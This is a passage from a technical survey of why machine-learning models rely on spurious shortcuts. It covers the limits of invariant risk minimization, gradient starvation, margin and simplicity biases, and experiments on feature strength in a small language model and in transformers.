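This case follows a construction in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), which gives the general conditions. In the paper's model, some features have the same normal distribution given the label in every environment. Another dₑ features, called environmental, have class means and variances that can change between environments. The input is a function of all these features that loses no information about them. The paper assumes unlimited data from E training environments.

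If that function and the representation are both linear, the result depends on whether E exceeds dₑ. When E > dₑ, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and supports a nonzero classifier uses no environmental features, apart from degenerate cases such as means that always add up to 3. When E ≤ dₑ and the vectors of environmental means are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower error than the best predictor based on the invariant features. The minimum of the IRM objective must therefore use features that can change.

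A representation made only of environmental features can even have lower training error than one made only of invariant features, as the sum alone does in the table. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens in every training environment where the combined environmental signal is stronger, relative to its noise, than the invariant signal, as long as the classes are not too unbalanced. They also show that similar objectives fail in the same way, including one that penalizes differences in error between environments.

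This requirement is still weaker than that of Arjovsky and colleagues' original theorem, which requires roughly d − r + d/r environments for d-dimensional inputs and a representation of rank r. For d = 100 and r = 10, that is 100 environments, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition requires only 21 if there are 20 environmental features. But they consider even E > dₑ unlikely to hold for complex data. For chest scans, five hospitals would be too few if more than four features of the scans varied with the hospital.

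Other results need only two environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, one for the digit and one for the color. Any two environments with different color-flipping rates then determine every invariant predictor. The paper extends this to any finite set of inputs and labels, if the environments belong to a family that varies analytically with some parameter. (An analytic function's behavior on any small interval determines it everywhere.) Almost any two environments from such a family suffice for the full IRM objective. Without analyticity, even infinitely many environments may not be enough. The paper constructs a continuous family in which training on every environment in the first quarter of the parameter's range still gives the wrong set of invariant predictors, because the family behaves differently later in the range.

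The results differ because the two settings allow different numbers of representations. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a grouping that depends on a shortcut would pass in two environments only by coincidence. Continuous features can be mixed in infinitely many proportions, so developers with only two environments can nearly always find a mixture that passes. In the case above, two environments would be enough if Z₁ and Z₂ were separate columns of a table and the method could only keep or drop whole columns. Every subset of columns that contains a shortcut has different best coefficients in the two environments. Only the equally weighted sum has the same best coefficient in both, and the method could not form that sum.

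### Nonlinear representations

Counting environments no longer helps when the representation is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the mean of each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's examples. They then construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features inside the balls but uses all the features outside them, with the weights ERM would give them.

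Suppose for simplicity that the environmental features have variance 1, and choose a number ε > 1 that sets the radius of the balls to √(εdₑ). The fraction of training examples outside the balls is then at most

p = exp(−dₑ × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

The penalty in the practical IRM objective is proportional to p², apart from a factor that depends on ε, dₑ and the size of the means. For ε = 2 and dₑ = 100 environmental features, p is about 4 in a million, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant in training. Distinguishing it from the truly invariant predictor would take an enormous sample.

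The theorem guarantees that the predictor reverts to ERM on all but a fraction q of examples from a new environment if the new mean is at least (√ε + δ)√dₑ away from every training mean and its mirror image, where q = 2E exp(−δ²)/(δ√π). In the example with 100 features, a smaller distance is enough. If the new mean is at distance D from a training mean, a new example's expected squared distance from that training mean is D² + 100. The ball's squared radius is 200, so a typical example falls outside once D exceeds 10, which is one standard deviation per feature. If the link between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, and ERM's weights for those features were reasonably good in every training environment, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5 percent minus q.

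*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* objects that this example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. It cites an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. The objection limits the result but doesn't refute it, since environments with many features tend to be far apart. But with only 2 environmental features and ε = 2, p is 78 percent and the theorem guarantees very little. The theorem also establishes only that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, not that training would find it.

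Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that the problem disappears if the training environments cover the whole space of possible environments. They add that one could then expect ERM to do just as well.

### The practical penalty is weaker than the full constraint

IRMv1 may miss the right answer even when two environments are enough to determine it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with labels of +1 and −1. The digit predicts the wrong label 10 percent of the time in every environment. The color predicts the wrong label 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 25 percent in the other and 90 percent at test. The table shows half the mean squared error of each predictor, with the IRMv1 penalty at full strength.

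| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full objective gives a predictor that outputs 0.8 or −0.8 according to the digit alone. The predictor from the penalized version outputs 0.96 when digit and color both indicate +1, and 0.29 when only the digit does. The true average labels in those two cases are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. So the penalized predictor is overconfident when the features agree and underconfident when they disagree. The penalty measures only whether scaling all outputs by the same factor would reduce the loss, and the two errors cancel out in that measurement. Adding more training environments in which the color is wrong less than 28 percent of the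 time doesn't change the result.

The damage here is to the predictor's confidence. All the trained predictors in the table make the same decisions, because they all follow the digit when they have to choose a label. With the original Colored MNIST rates, the penalized objective does select the digit rule. In the paper's experiments with neural networks trained on images with the failure case's rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error.

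Finite samples can also make IRM fail. When the digit gives the wrong label 25 percent of the time and the color does so 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time in three environments, both versions of IRM find the digit rule. But if sampling noise moves each of these rates by half a percentage point or less, a very large λ yields the predictor that always returns 0, because no useful rule is exactly invariant any more. A moderate λ can avoid this, but according to the paper, there is no known principled way to choose it. In the original Colored MNIST experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues selected their IRM network partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which a developer who doesn't yet know the shift can't do.

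### Missing environment labels

All these results assume that developers know which environment each example came from. If someone has pooled and shuffled the data, developers can't in general infer the environments by clustering the examples or looking for those on which a model does badly. Two hypothetical versions of Colored MNIST show why.

| | Shape wrong, environment 1 | Shape wrong, environment 2 | Color wrong, environment 1 | Color wrong, environment 2 |
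|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 25% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Version B | 20% | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Shape is invariant in version A, and color is invariant in version B. Suppose the environments are the same size and errors in shape and color are independent within each one. After pooling, shape is wrong 25 percent of the time and color 15 percent of the time in both versions, and the errors are still independent, so the pooled distributions are identical. Any procedure that works from pooled data, including one that first guesses the environments, must therefore give the same answer for both versions and be wrong for at least one.

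Lin and colleagues prove more generally in *ZIN* (2022) that learning invariant features from pooled data is impossible without further assumptions or information. They propose inferring the environments with the help of auxiliary variables. In the example, a date would be enough if environment 1 came from an earlier year. But the auxiliary variable must not itself disturb the relation to be kept. If developers split the data by whether shape gave the right label, for instance, shape would look like the least stable feature.

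### Labels that mark the shortcuts

Developers who can name a shortcut don't need several environments. Makar and colleagues assume that each training example has a main label Y and an auxiliary label V for the shortcut, such as a photograph's background. The model doesn't need V after training. They consider binary labels and images that Y and V jointly produce. Y and V are correlated, but neither causes the other. Y affects the image only through some part X*, which a suitable function could recover from the image. The shifts they consider change only the relationship between Y and V.

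The method first reweights the training examples so that V and Y become independent. An example with labels y and v gets the weight

P(Y = y) × P(V = v) / P(Y = y, V = v)

In the reweighted population, the best possible predictor uses only X*, and Makar and colleagues prove that its error is the same under all the shifts they consider. The method then penalizes the model if the distribution of its internal representation differs between the two values of V. Without the weights, this penalty would suppress useful information. Photographs with water in the background mostly show water birds in the original data, so even a representation of the bird's body would differ between backgrounds.

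This method can't handle complete correlation because its weights require every combination of Y and V to occur in the training data. A combination that never occurs would need an infinite weight. When the correlation is nearly complete, the method becomes very noisy. In the earlier data set with 10 counterexamples among 10,000, if both labels are evenly balanced, each counterexample gets a weight of 500 and every other example a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then only about 40. The penalty reduces this noise by ruling out many predictors that depend on V.

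Developers may have dozens of auxiliary labels and not know which ones mark shortcuts. In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, Zheng and Makar propose two tests and illustrate them with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. To mark a shortcut that matters, an auxiliary label must be related to the disease once the other auxiliary labels are known, and to the image once the disease and the other auxiliary labels are known. Camera quality can pass both tests because it affects the photograph directly and may vary with the kind of patient a clinic sees. High sugar intake passes the first test because it contributes to the disease, but it fails the second because it affects how the retina looks only through the disease.

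Statistical tests of this kind lose power when one of the variables is a whole image. Zheng and Makar therefore train a model on half the data to predict the auxiliary labels from the image, and run the second test on its predictions for the other half. This is valid only if some model in the class they train can predict each shortcut label from the image perfectly, or with a small enough error if the labels are binary. Because irrelevant labels are discarded, only combinations of the disease and the remaining labels have to occur in the data, which is far easier to satisfy than a requirement covering every label.

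These methods address the problem of missing environments, but they require a different kind of outside knowledge. Neither the tests nor the penalty covers a shortcut that nobody recorded, such as an unnoticed metal token.

### The search itself may be too hard

Even if the developers have measured every relevant variable as a separate column, know the environments, and have so much data that sampling error is negligible, they still have to search the subsets of features for an invariant one. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰.

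A method that tests features one at a time can miss the causal ones. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where both causes have variance 1 and their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in another. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, and the same holds for X₂. Each cause therefore looks like a shortcut when tested alone, and the coefficients are stable only when the regression includes both.

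Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They consider linear regression in two environments whose covariances are known exactly, and ask whether least squares gives the same nonzero coefficients in both for some nonempty subset of features. This question is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always answer it in time polynomial in the number of features, then every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve (P = NP).

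The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a regression problem. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether k clauses can all hold together, where each clause requires at least one of three statements to be true. Of the eight ways to assign true or false to three statements, seven satisfy the clause. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each of these seven ways, plus one extra feature, making 7k + 1 in total. In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated, and every subset has coefficients equal to 1. In the second, two features are correlated if they represent contradictory assignments, which moves the coefficients away from 1. The extra feature forces any invariant subset to contain exactly k of the others. These k features represent one way of satisfying each clause, with no contradictions, so they give a solution to the 3SAT problem.

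The problem stays hard, in a slightly weaker technical sense, even when developers know in advance that the data identify the answer, so ambiguity doesn't cause the difficulty. It also stays hard when most features are uncorrelated with one another. Even approximating the answer is hard. If P ≠ NP, then for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative error below d^(−ε), where d is the number of features. Gu and colleagues contrast this with the search for a small set of predictive features, where fast approximate methods such as the lasso have useful guarantees.

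The problem becomes tractable under extra assumptions about the invariant features. If they are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, developers can test each feature alone and keep those with stable coefficients. A weaker assumption is that each invariant feature belongs to some invariant subset of at most k features, which developers can find by testing every subset up to that size. The pair X₁ and X₂ meets this condition with k = 2. With 100 features, there are 5,050 subsets to test for k = 2 and 166,750 for k = 3. Both methods also require environments that differ enough to make the coefficients unstable for any subset containing a shortcut correlated with the noise in Y.

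Gu and colleagues build a method on the weaker condition. For each feature, it finds the small subset containing that feature whose predictions vary least between environments, and it uses the remaining variation as the price of giving the feature any weight:

minimize: pooled squared error + γ × the sum over features j of (variation of j) × |coefficient of j|

Features in a stable subset incur no penalty. If the condition holds, the solution moves continuously from least squares to the causal coefficients as γ rises from zero. If it doesn't, the method still has the lowest worst-case error, relative to always predicting zero, over a set of shifts that allows larger changes in features that were less stable in training. Like anchor regression, it can therefore be useful without finding the causes.

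The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it rules out only a fast method that is reliable for every data set with many features. Brute force is feasible for 20 features, and Gu and colleagues mention an earlier method based on gradient descent that performs well in practice, although it is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

### Causes that were never measured

A search cannot find a cause that is missing from the data, and the missing cause can also keep it from finding causes that are present. In the example with two correlated causes, if the data did not include X₂, no subset of the features would pass the invariance test, so a method that requires invariance would discard X₁ even though it is a cause.

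A method that searches for invariant features might also return a substitute for the causal feature. Suppose nobody measured how much patients smoke, but every training hospital gave them the same questionnaire, and smoking is equally common at all the hospitals. The answers may then have the same relation to lung disease at every hospital without causing it. Adding more hospitals of the same kind would strengthen the evidence that this relation is invariant, even though a change in the questionnaire's wording could alter it.

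For images, the causes of the label are often missing from the input. In Makar and colleagues' model, for instance, the most that any method can recover from the pixels is X*, which is an effect of the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the label as the cause of the invariant features, but note that their model can equally be read with the features causing the label. In that model, even a method that recovered the invariant features perfectly could not determine whether they were causes or effects of the label.

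## Why training favors shortcuts: proofs and controlled experiments

Training can settle on a shortcut even when the data contain a better feature and enough examples to show that it is better. In Colored MNIST, ERM favored color because color predicted the training labels more accurately than shape did. But when the intended feature determines the label, as a bird's body determines its species, a model could reach zero training error using that feature alone. If the model still relies on the background, the cause must be how gradient descent selects among the rules that fit the training data.

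### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent changes a model's weights step by step in the direction that most reduces the loss. For classification, developers usually use the logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy. If the labels y are +1 and −1 and the model's output is f(x), the margin of an example is m = y × f(x). The margin is positive when the model's decision is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The loss and the size of its slope are

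loss = log(1 + e^(−m))
slope = 1/(1 + e^m)

The slope is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.0025 at m = 6, so examples that a model already classifies correctly and confidently have almost no further influence on its weights.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) traces many shortcuts to this property of the loss. When the model learns a feature quickly, the margins of all the examples that contain it rise. Those examples then stop producing the gradients from which the model would have learned other features.

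A linear model with two perfectly predictive features shows the effect. The weaker feature equals y, the easier one equals a × y, and both weights start at zero. Each step changes the easier feature's weight a times as much as the weaker one's. The table describes the model after a training time of 100, such as 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Scale a of the easier feature | Margin | Weight on the weaker feature | Weaker feature's share of the margin |
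|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 4.57 | 4.57 | 100% |
| 1 | 5.28 | 2.64 | 50% |
| 3 | 6.90 | 0.69 | 10% |
| 10 | 9.22 | 0.09 | 1% |

With a = 3, the slope has fallen to 0.001 by this time. The weaker feature's weight would need a training time of about 7 × 10¹⁸ to reach 4.57, the value it reaches when that feature is the only one. If the easier feature later reverses its sign, the margin becomes −5.5 and the model misclassifies every example with high confidence.

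Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation in a similar way for very wide neural networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their weights during training. In their definition, a feature is a direction computed from the network and the training data, and each feature has a numerical strength. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength contribute to the same examples and the network is trained with the logistic loss and a small penalty on the weights.

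Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary. The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), whose paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

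As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. It restored the curved boundary, but it would not help in the linear case. There the two features agree on every example, so every gradient step still favors the easier one by a to 1, whatever the penalty on the outputs. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature stays reliable, because it keeps the model from fitting weaker features that would have led to overfitting.

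### The preference for large margins

Many linear rules can fit the training data perfectly. Given enough time, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches one of them, the max-margin rule. This is the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

The preference for large margins doesn't favor shortcuts by itself. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider data in which the intended feature equals y and the shortcut equals y or −y. With weight w on the intended feature and s on the shortcut, the majority examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, require w + s ≥ 1, and the minority examples, where it disagrees, require w − s ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 1 and s = 0, however rare the minority is. Nagarajan and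 colleagues identify two properties of real data that change this result.

They call the first a geometric skew. A large group of examples contains more hard cases than a small one, so classifying the whole group by the intended feature takes larger weights. For example, suppose the intended feature is as weak as 0.2 in some majority examples but never weaker than 1 in the few minority examples. The constraints are now 0.2w + s ≥ 1 and w − s ≥ 1. Without the shortcut, w has to be 5, which gives a sum of squares of 25. With the shortcut, w = 5/3 and s = 2/3 are enough, and the sum of squares is 3.2. The max-margin rule therefore uses the shortcut. If the shortcut reverses, the rule misclassifies every example whose intended feature is weaker than 0.4.

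For a shortcut with values of +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on s in terms of r, the size of the weights needed for the minority alone divided by the size needed for all the data, using only the intended features:

1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1

As the minority shrinks, r tends to fall. At r = 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. As r approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight toward zero.

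The other property, a statistical skew, matters because real training stops after a finite time. If the shortcut in the four-point data agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, the first gradient step moves its weight 80 percent as far as the intended feature's, because 90 percent of the examples push it up and 10 percent push it down. Later steps reduce the shortcut's relative weight only slowly, since the gradients have become small. With the closely related loss e^(−m), after a training time of 1,000 the intended feature's weight is 6.4 and the shortcut's is 1.1, a ratio of 17 percent. This model classifies all four kinds of points correctly, but it would fail if the shortcut reversed and became about six times as large as in training. Training a thousand times longer only reduces the ratio to 8 percent.

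To separate this effect from that of geometry in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with the shortcut matching the label and one with it opposing the label. They duplicated the matching images until there were ten for every opposing image. Duplicates don't change the max-margin rule, yet networks trained on the skewed set relied more on the shortcut, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

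Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that the max-margin rule can also fail through memorized noise. Their inputs have 300 coordinates. One equals the label, one is a shortcut that takes the values +10 and −10 and matches the label 90 percent of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a final loss of about 10⁻⁹, but had below 40 percent accuracy on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

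Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the intended feature, it can supply the same margin with a tenth of the weight. The shortcut is wrong on about 100 training examples, and the model fits those by memorizing their noise. This takes little weight when there are many noise coordinates, because the margin that memorized noise adds to the counterexamples grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the disturbance to all the other examples grows only with the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the max-margin rule depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature when the counterexamples are few enough and the shortcut and the number of coordinates are large enough. This doesn't require the model to have more weights than training examples, the excess capacity that earlier work often blamed.

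They propose aiming for equal margins instead of large ones, because the intended feature gives every example the same margin, whereas a shortcut raises some margins and lowers others. They prove that when there are fewer coordinates than examples, a linear rule with the same margin on every example must use the intended feature alone. Their training losses therefore start to rise again once a margin passes a threshold, as the loss in spectral decoupling does. On several vision and language tasks, these losses matched or outperformed two-stage training methods that need more computation. The argument assumes that the intended feature determines the label. In Colored MNIST the labels are noisy, so even the correct shape rule has negative margins on a quarter of the examples.

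### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can also favor a simple feature when a large-margin rule would use other features too. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in its best decision boundary. A linear feature needs one piece, because its positive values all belong to one class and its negative values to the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the two classes alternate in five bands.

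Shah and colleagues' main synthetic data set has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 is enough to determine the label. A network could get a far larger margin by combining them all, but fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear feature alone. Randomizing that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while randomizing all the slab features had no effect. When the researchers removed the linear feature, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100 percent accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

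The same thing happened in an experiment with images, each showing a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

A shortcut can lower accuracy even without distribution shift. In the results above, any of the features was enough to predict the labels, so relying on just one could be harmless on data like the training data. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature predict only 95 percent of the labels and combined it with 7-slab features that each predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and reached about 95 percent test accuracy, five points less than the same networks reached without it. An extensive search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help.

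Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a 3-slab feature. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear feature are large, while those on the slab feature have hardly moved from their starting values. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such experiments use partly synthetic data because the field has no general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

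If shortcuts are simple, a very simple model should be able to detect them. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) tested this on another version of colored digits in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. A deep network scored 99.9 percent on colored test images but only 38.4 percent on ordinary ones. A model with no hidden layers came within three points of the deep network on the colored images, which should make a developer suspicious of the task. In another experiment, they added small colored lines to 30 percent of the training images. They trained a small network first, then trained a large one with less weight on the images the small one had classified confidently. This made the large network less dependent on the lines but slightly less accurate on ordinary data. The method assumes that an easy solution is probably wrong, so it would also suppress a causal feature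 that was easy to learn.

### Predictivity against availability

Shah and colleagues varied how complex a feature was. Hermann and colleagues designed experiments in which they could set predictivity and availability separately.

They generate two hidden numbers for each example, a shortcut feature z_s and a core (intended) feature z_c. Given the label y, these are normally distributed with means yμ_s and yμ_c, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The predictivity of each feature is the probability that its sign matches the label, and depends only on its μ. The core feature always has a predictivity of 0.9, which corresponds to μ = 1.28. A predictivity of 0.85 corresponds to μ = 1.04. To control availability, they multiply each number by an amplification factor and place it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. The network trains on 3,200 examples of this input.

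Shortcut bias is a model's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the best possible classifier, which gives z_s about 40 percent of the weight it gives z_c when the predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9. To measure it, Hermann and colleagues take a grid of 900 pairs (z_s, z_c), record the decision ŷ for each, coded as +1 or −1, and calculate

reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|
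shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best classifier

Reliance is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favored the more amplified one. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, the bias grew with the number of layers. Networks with nonlinear activation functions (ReLU or tanh) were more biased than networks of the same size with linear ones, and a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. Passing the core feature through random nonlinear layers, which the network then had to undo, also increased the bias.

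In the image experiments, the color of a circle encoded the shortcut and the color of a square encoded the core feature. A ResNet-18, a widely used image network, relied more on the shortcut as the circle grew relative to the square. It remained biased toward a larger circle even when the circle was less predictive. This may help explain why image models often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

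Hermann and colleagues also derive the bias mathematically. They approximate a wide network with one hidden layer by kernel regression, and calculate how sensitive its predictions are to a change in each feature's amplification. For a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. For a ReLU network they differ, and the sign of the difference is the sign of

a_s²μ_s² − a_c²μ_c²

where a_s and a_c are the amplification factors. A ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of a and μ. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut wins once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature. The formula predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, and the derivation also assumes small variances and a simplified kernel.

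The result for linear networks is compatible with that of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model followed an amplified shortcut, because the classes overlap only in Hermann and colleagues' data. With overlap, no linear rule fits every example, and the logistic loss has a single best rule. Multiplying a feature by 64 then divides its best weight by 64, so the decisions stay the same once training has converged. In Puli and colleagues' data, many rules fit perfectly, and the scale of the features determines which of them has the smallest weights.

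Hermann and colleagues varied how well the background of a photograph predicted whether the bird in it was a water bird or a land bird, while keeping the bird's own predictivity at 0.99. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than the best classifier's would have. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or removing the background's color reduced the loss of accuracy. Hermann and colleagues also found that a model that classified faces as attractive similarly relied too heavily on smiling.

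### Feature strength in a language model

Text features have no obvious equivalent of amplification or pixel count to indicate their availability, but one can infer it from which of two competing features a model relies on. Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, did this for 37 binary features, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, whether it contains code, and whether it makes a false claim.

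In each contest, the two features are perfectly correlated in the training data. For example, every Spanish passage contains code and no English passage does. After training, the classifier labels Spanish passages without code and English passages with code, where the two features imply different labels. The average log-odds on these two groups show which feature the classifier relies on more, and by how much. The experimenters ran 1,326 contests, testing 663 pairs of features with the correlation in both directions. They repeated the contests for fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights, and for linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

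They then gave each feature a strength, a single number like a chess rating, so that the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one wins a contest. When a pair was left out of the estimate, the strengths still predicted its winner 92.4 percent of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5 percent for probes. The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A developer who wants to detect lies therefore has particular reason to worry about other differences between the honest and dishonest training examples.

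A feature's strength in fine-tuning was only weakly correlated with its strength for probes, so availability depends on the training method as well as on the model and the data. Strength for probes roughly matched how far the feature moved the model's average activations, but that distance explained much less about strength in fine-tuning. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted a fine-tuned classifier toward it but hardly changed a probe.

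A single number per feature also doesn't always predict which feature a model will learn. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. These findings are preliminary. AI systems wrote the passages and most of the code, and the human who designed the experiments thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

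### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Most of the proofs above concern linear models or networks that behave almost linearly during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They train both layers with standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network can't memorize its training data.

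The input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂. This is the XOR problem, in which the label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, and neither predicts the label alone. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

In a very short first phase of training, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as its output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially and overtake all the others. By the next phase, the majority examples have large margins and produce little gradient, so the shortcut grows more slowly and the XOR feature stays suppressed, which is a form of gradient starvation.

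At the end, accuracy approaches 100 percent on the majority and 0 percent on the minority as d grows. Without the shortcut, about the same number of examples would have been enough to learn XOR. But the proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns XOR in a separate group of hidden units without forgetting the shortcut. The difference matters for methods that retrain only the last layer, because they can't succeed unless the earlier layers have learned the intended feature.

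Li and colleagues saw a similar order on colored digits: the network learned color quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images made the shortcut bias worse, and smaller batches reduced it. They attribute the effect of batch size to the randomness of the training steps. In their theoretical model, this randomness favors the core feature, while training on all the data at once favors the shortcut. They assume that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the two features.

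### When a stronger shortcut helps

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports a case in which a shortcut does less harm the more often it agrees with the label, the opposite of what the results above suggest. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, on sequences of five integers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. The spurious ratio r is the fraction of the 16,384 training examples on which the two agree.

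A training run counts as generalizing if at least one of its checkpoints gets a perfect score on 2,048 test examples where the shortcut is always wrong. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs that generalized.

| Transformer | r = 0.50 | r = 0.70 | r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
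| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

One-layer models at the higher ratios mostly kept relying on the shortcut for all 15,000 passes through the data. Two-layer models did better as the shortcut became stronger, and they showed a similar pattern when the shortcut was the first number instead of the largest. In a version with three classes, a shortcut that agrees with the label a third of the time is useless. The two-layer, two-head model generalized in 0 percent of runs at r = 0.33, but in 93 percent at r = 0.15 and 90 percent at r = 0.50. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how far the ratio is from chance, in either direction.

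Chou and Hoang's explanation, shortcut saturation, begins like gradient starvation. The model learns the shortcut, and the examples that agree with it stop producing gradients. But the model now gets the counterexamples wrong, so they keep producing large gradients, which could drive a model with enough capacity to replace the shortcut with the true rule. The linear example of starvation had no counterexamples to correct the model, whereas here, at r = 0.90, about 1,600 of the training examples are counterexamples.

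The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, as Chou and Hoang acknowledge. At r = 0.90, the gradient per example was 17 times as large for counterexamples as for other examples in the two-layer, two-head models. But it was still 9 times as large in the one-layer, one-head models, which never generalized. A ratio of 9 would be expected of any model that has stopped improving. Its total gradient is close to zero, so the gradients from the 10 percent of examples that are counterexamples must nearly cancel those from the other 90 percent. A large ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is about to abandon the shortcut.

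The criterion for generalizing is also generous, since it counts any run that reaches a perfect score at some point. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs at r = 0.90 did so, but 15 of them later returned almost to the shortcut. At r = 0.50, the shortcut contains no information about the label, so the failures there can't come from relying on a useful shortcut. They show that the true rule is hard to learn from balanced data, and that an imperfect shortcut can somehow help a model learn it.

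Even so, the experiment contradicts the view that stronger shortcuts always hurt. It also complicates the common advice to balance the data by removing majority examples until the shortcut is useless, since balanced data gave the two-layer models their worst results. Chou and Hoang didn't test methods that reweight groups of examples. The XOR proof is compatible with their finding because it concerns a setting where counterexamples to the shortcut become vanishingly rare. A stronger shortcut can speed up learning while enough counterexamples remain, but complete correlation leaves none.

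### The limits of toy data

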